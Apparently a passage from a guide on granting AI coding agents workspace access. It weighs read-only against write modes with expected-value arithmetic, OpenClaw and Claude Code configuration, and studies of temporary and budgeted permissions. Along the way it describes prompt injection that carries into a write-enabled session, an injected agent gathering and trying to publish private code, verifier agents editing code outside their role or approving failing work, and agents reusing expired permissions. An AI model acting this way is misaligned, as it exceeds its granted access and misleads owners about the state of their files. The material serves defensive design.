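These numbers are invented. Each task has a benefit of 100. Reading the workspace has an expected disclosure loss of 10, and writing to it adds an expected file loss of 20. Each cell gives the chance of success and the resulting value.

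| Task | `none` | `ro` | `rw` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless task | 0.95, value **95** | 0.95, value 85 | 0.95, value 65 |
| Log analysis | 0.05, value 5 | 0.90, value **80** | 0.95, value 65 |
| Bug fix | 0.05, value 5 | 0.30, value 20 | 0.90, value **60** |

For log analysis, write access raises the chance of success by 0.05, perhaps because some tools need to create files. That gain is worth 5, well below the added loss of 20. For the bug fix, write access raises the chance of success by 0.60, a gain worth 60. With these losses, `rw` is better only if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.20.

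### How staging and larger losses change the answer

Suppose the agent fixes the bug in a copy. The chance of success falls to 0.85, because some merges fail, and the review costs 5 in the owner's time. If the review catches 90% of the damage, the expected file loss falls from 20 to 2:

85 − 10 − 2 − 5 = 68.

Staging then beats direct write access, which has a value of 60. If the review catches only half the damage, the expected file loss is 10 and staging is also worth 60, so it has no advantage. An owner who accepts changes without reading them saves the 5 deducted for review but catches no damage, which lowers the value to 55, below that of direct write access. A 90% catch rate is optimistic for a long list of changes, given how readily people approve dangerous commands in experiments.

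The cost of a loss matters just as much. The expected file loss of 20 could come from a 2% chance of losing files worth 1,000. If the folder also holds the firm's only copy of its accounts, the same accident might cost 5,000. The expected loss would then be 100, and the value of `rw` would drop to −20, making `ro` the better choice at 20. The two modes are equally valuable when the files are worth 3,000. If a good backup reduces the cost of restoring the files to 100, the expected loss falls to 2 and the value of `rw` rises to 78.

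For log analysis, disclosure is the larger concern. If the logs contain customers' medical records, the expected disclosure loss might be 90, which would make the value of `ro` 0, below the 5 for `none`. In that case, the owner should remove the records or find another way to do the job. Even the mode with the highest value can be worse than doing the work by hand.

### Limits of an expected value

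An owner can estimate the chance of success by running a few typical jobs in each mode, much as Shi and colleagues do when they remove one permission at a time. The chance of harm is harder to estimate because serious accidents are rare and nobody knows how many runs went well.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, consider automation acceptable when its expected benefit exceeds the insurance premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk. They estimate losses from records of agents' tool calls, which cut the average pricing error from 17,700 to 569 in their test environment. Their method requires a defined role, bounded permissions and comparable records, so an agent whose access keeps changing would presumably be harder to insure.

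Even with accurate estimates, a large enough benefit can outweigh almost any risk in the formula. If the benefit of the log analysis rises to 1,000, the extra 0.05 chance of success is worth 50, and the formula now favors `rw`, at 920 against 890, although the task only involves reading.

In *Agentic Data Environments*, Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from the equation "Value = Benefits − Costs". They point out that benefits build up over many successful runs, while a loss can be sudden and permanent. An agent that estimates last quarter's revenue from tax records can produce a wrong number, but one that also corrects the records and files the return can get its owner fined. Ang and colleagues argue that people therefore judge automation by its worst case, and that a better average won't persuade them while a catastrophe remains plausible.

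One remedy is to add a limit that no benefit can offset. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) uses a threshold *H* for an unacceptable loss and a maximum tolerated probability *ε* of exceeding it. For access modes, the rule becomes: choose the mode with the highest *V*, but only among modes where

Pr(loss > *H*) ≤ *ε*.

If *H* is 4,000 and *ε* is 0.1%, a 2% chance of losing accounts worth 5,000 rules out `rw`, whatever the benefit. A backup that makes the loss easy to repair would allow `rw` again. This rule seems closer to how a careful owner thinks, and it requires only a rough idea of the worst outcomes.

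### Guests in OpenClaw

The right mode also depends on who instructs the agent. An owner who asks for a bug fix suffers the consequences of a mistake, while a guest on the same OpenClaw installation could damage files that belong to everyone.

OpenClaw therefore caps guests whose role requires a sandbox at read-only access (`ro`) and gives them a separate sandbox workspace for writing. Sessions without a required sandbox keep their configured mode.

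The cap removes only write access, so a guest can still have the agent read the shared workspace when the configured mode is `ro` or `rw`. An operator who keeps confidential invoices there has to set `none` for guests.

For a guest who needs to write code, `none` is safer and more useful than `ro` because it hides the shared workspace and leaves the private Git checkout writable.

### Planning first, writing later

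Many tasks need different access at different stages. To fix `amount`, the agent first has to find out why the script crashes, which requires only reading. Suppose half of all reported bugs turn out to be misunderstandings and need no fix. If the owner grants write access only after the diagnosis, the expected loss per report falls from our invented figure of 20 files to 10.

Claude Code has a plan mode, in which Claude can use read-only tools and plan without editing source files. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the user presses Shift+Tab to change modes. Getting from auto mode to plan mode takes three presses and passes through `acceptEdits`, which approves file edits automatically, so it is worth checking the status bar. Users of OpenAI's Codex can switch modes with the `/permissions` command.

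Switching between modes can fail. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent whose earlier version sometimes failed to leave plan mode and stayed read-only until a person stepped in. The developers replaced the switch with a separate planning agent that has only read-only tools. It explores the code and hands over a plan, which the user approves or asks to have revised. The main agent keeps full access throughout, so an owner who wants the whole first stage to be read-only has to restrict the main agent too.

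Text from the reading stage can also cause harm later. If a file contains an injected instruction to delete the invoices, the agent can't obey it under `ro`, but the instruction is still in the conversation when the agent gets write access. It is safer for a person to end the session, read the plan and give it to a new session with write access. The plan could still contain the instruction, but the person has a good chance of noticing it in a page of text.

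### A coding agent and a reviewing agent

An owner can also split the work between two agents, with write access for one and read-only access for the other. In OpenClaw, the settings for an individual agent override the defaults, so the relevant lines for the totals project could look like this:

```json5
{
  agents: {
    defaults: {
      sandbox: { mode: "all", scope: "agent", workspaceAccess: "none" },
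    },
    entries: {
      coder: { workspace: "~/totals", sandbox: { workspaceAccess: "rw" } },
      reviewer: { workspace: "~/totals", sandbox: { workspaceAccess: "ro" } },
    },
  },
}
```

Any other agent gets `none`. The reviewer sees the same files as the coder, including edits in progress, so it should start after the coder has finished. Otherwise the coder can change a file that the reviewer has already approved.

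In OpenClaw, an agent's own tool policy can only tighten the general one, but its sandbox settings can either tighten or loosen the defaults. A default workspace access of `none` therefore doesn't stop someone from adding an agent with `rw`.

In Claude Code, subagents (helpers that the main agent starts) inherit the main agent's mode if it is one of the permissive ones, such as `acceptEdits`. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) therefore recommends making a reviewer read-only by limiting its list of tools to `Read`, `Grep` and `Glob`. The list should leave out `Agent` so that the reviewer can't pass work to a subagent with more access.

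Some agents need a level between `ro` and `rw`. Madatha proposes five permission tiers for coding agents, including `scribe` for agents that write documentation. A scribe has no shell and can write only within declared folders. Products differ in how well they enforce such limits. Claude Code rejects tools that aren't on an agent's allowed list, but Madatha found little or no such enforcement in several other products, including Codex.

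*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) tested whether enforcing roles improves agents' work. A planner read the full requirements, an executor edited the code from a short brief, and a verifier checked read-only evidence against the requirements before giving a verdict. One setup enforced these roles with separate containers, while the other only described them in prompts and let the agents share tools and conversation history.

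The two setups passed about equally often across 400 valid runs. But enforcement cut the verifier's attempts to edit the code from 256 to 72, so the verifier kept more closely to its role. Some of that effect may come from the separate conversation histories.

The verifiers stayed in role but were still unreliable. In a related experiment, they approved 49% of the submissions that failed the automatic tests, ranging from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. In another experiment, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. Newer models may review better, but a reviewing agent shouldn't be the only check before changes reach the real files.

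Teams also scored about 7 to 10 points lower than a single agent on the easiest three fifths of tasks. They scored 15.7 points higher on the fifth of tasks that were hardest for a single agent. For a fix as small as the `amount` one, a single agent with write access and a good set of tests is probably better.

### Should access change during a task?

Splitting a task still leaves each stage with a fixed mode, and critics object that an agent's needs change too often for this. Zhong and colleagues traced 130 of their 290 reports partly to rigid policies, and warn that users turn off limits that keep blocking legitimate work. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and argue for deciding access at each tool call instead of granting broad trust at the start.

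In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested temporary access with a system called PORTICO. In one example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to two source files. It starts with access to the first file and its test. When it requests the second, PORTICO checks the rules someone wrote for the task, finds the file listed as available on request and grants access. Once the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws that access. It refuses access to an unrelated packaging note throughout.

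The main comparison used Qwen3-Coder 30B on 37 coding tasks that required resources beyond the agent's starting access.

| Access | Task success | Stayed within the task's scope |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and narrow | 21% | 100% |
| Narrow, with temporary grants | 87% | 100% |
| Fixed, in a broader sandbox | 97% | 91% |

Temporary grants recovered most of the lost work. If the benefit is 100, moving from temporary grants to the broader sandbox gains another 10, so the move is worthwhile only if it adds less than 10 to the expected loss.

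The 21% success rate understates how well fixed narrow access usually works, because these tasks were designed to need more access. On 14 other tasks, where the surrounding files contained hostile or misleading material, fixed narrow access succeeded 94% of the time. The 100% score for staying in scope doesn't account for errors in the written rules, because the same rules both restricted the agent and determined its score. If the rules had wrongly permitted a file, PORTICO would have granted access to it and the score would not have counted this as a violation.

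In ten runs, the agent tried to reuse a permission whose purpose had ended. PORTICO, which withdraws such permissions, refused every attempt, while a version that never withdrew them allowed all ten.

Defenders of fixed limits want a boundary that the agent cannot change. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's security testers, recommends free read-write access inside the workspace, except for configuration files. The operating system should block writes to those files and to sensitive paths elsewhere, even if the user approves them. Other actions outside the boundary may go ahead if the user approves each one separately. If approvals carried over, a user who allowed a harmless edit to `~/.zshrc`, a file of commands that run when a terminal opens, would also have allowed a later malicious one.

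Madatha adds that ordinary code should enforce the controls, because one unpredictable model can't be trusted to control another. In Madatha's system, work can't move to the next phase until the required reviews are on record, even if the agent argues that it should.

This is a good reason not to let a model, such as the classifier that Noyan tested, grant access. But it doesn't rule out temporary access, because PORTICO also uses ordinary code and fixed rules. The remaining advantage of a fixed mode is simplicity. An owner can check `ro` with one test write, whereas rules for granting and withdrawing access may fail only after an unusual series of requests. PORTICO also needs every action to pass through tools it can interpret, and a single shell command can do many things.

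The two approaches work together if the fixed boundary sets the most access the agent can ever have. For example, an owner could let an agent gain write access to the totals project for an hour, while keeping the invoices read-only and allowing no access to the owner's keys. One fixed mode is enough for predictable jobs.

### Elastic least privilege

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a more flexible version of this arrangement. An agent starts with a small baseline of access and can borrow more within limits set by its owner, but some combinations of access are always forbidden. Each loan, or lease, expires after a fixed time and uses part of a budget that slowly refills. The agent can see how much of the budget a lease uses and can return access early.

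The base rate per minute of access is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. A multiplier raises this rate as the session approaches a forbidden combination. In the main example, an agent may not have all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change things or send them outside. If *p* is the share of these three that the session already has, the multiplier is 1/(1 − *p*), which is 1.5 for a session with one of them and 3 for a session with two. The ceiling blocks any request that would complete the set.

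The worked example uses a budget of 600 units. An agent has to fix a failing build in a public code repository. Anyone can post an issue there, so the agent is already exposed to untrusted input. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5, or 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository also gives the agent a way to send data outside, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3, or 12 units a minute. A surcharge for repeated requests raises this rate to about 14.

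| Plan | Time with write access | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read for 6 minutes, then read and write for 6 | 6 minutes | 93 |
| Request both for 20 minutes at the start | 20 minutes | 240 |

The plan that uses less of the budget is also safer. In a second example, an agent receives an injected instruction to collect private code and publish it. The agent gains read access to eight private repositories, but the budget does not allow a ninth. The ceiling then blocks the agent's request to publish. This block remains after the agent loses its read access, because the private code is still in its conversation.

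These are simulations with chosen parameters, and nobody has yet tested the system with real agents. They may ignore the prices, or save their budget by leaving tasks unfinished. The ceiling, the budget limit and the expiry of leases would still hold if all agent access goes through the system and every tool is labeled correctly.

The ceiling can also block legitimate work. An agent that has read public issues and private code needs a specific exception to publish any of that code, even if the owner wants it published. A prompt-injected agent could also deliberately use up the budget, leaving too little for the real task.

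For files, the budget's main weakness is that it measures how long an agent has access, but an agent can do damage in seconds. At 12 units a minute, the script that deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds would have used about 21 of the 600 units. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend requiring approval for each use of access whose misuse can't be undone, or forbidding such access outright. In a workspace, staging or a backup can make most such damage reversible, which protects the files better than a shorter lease.
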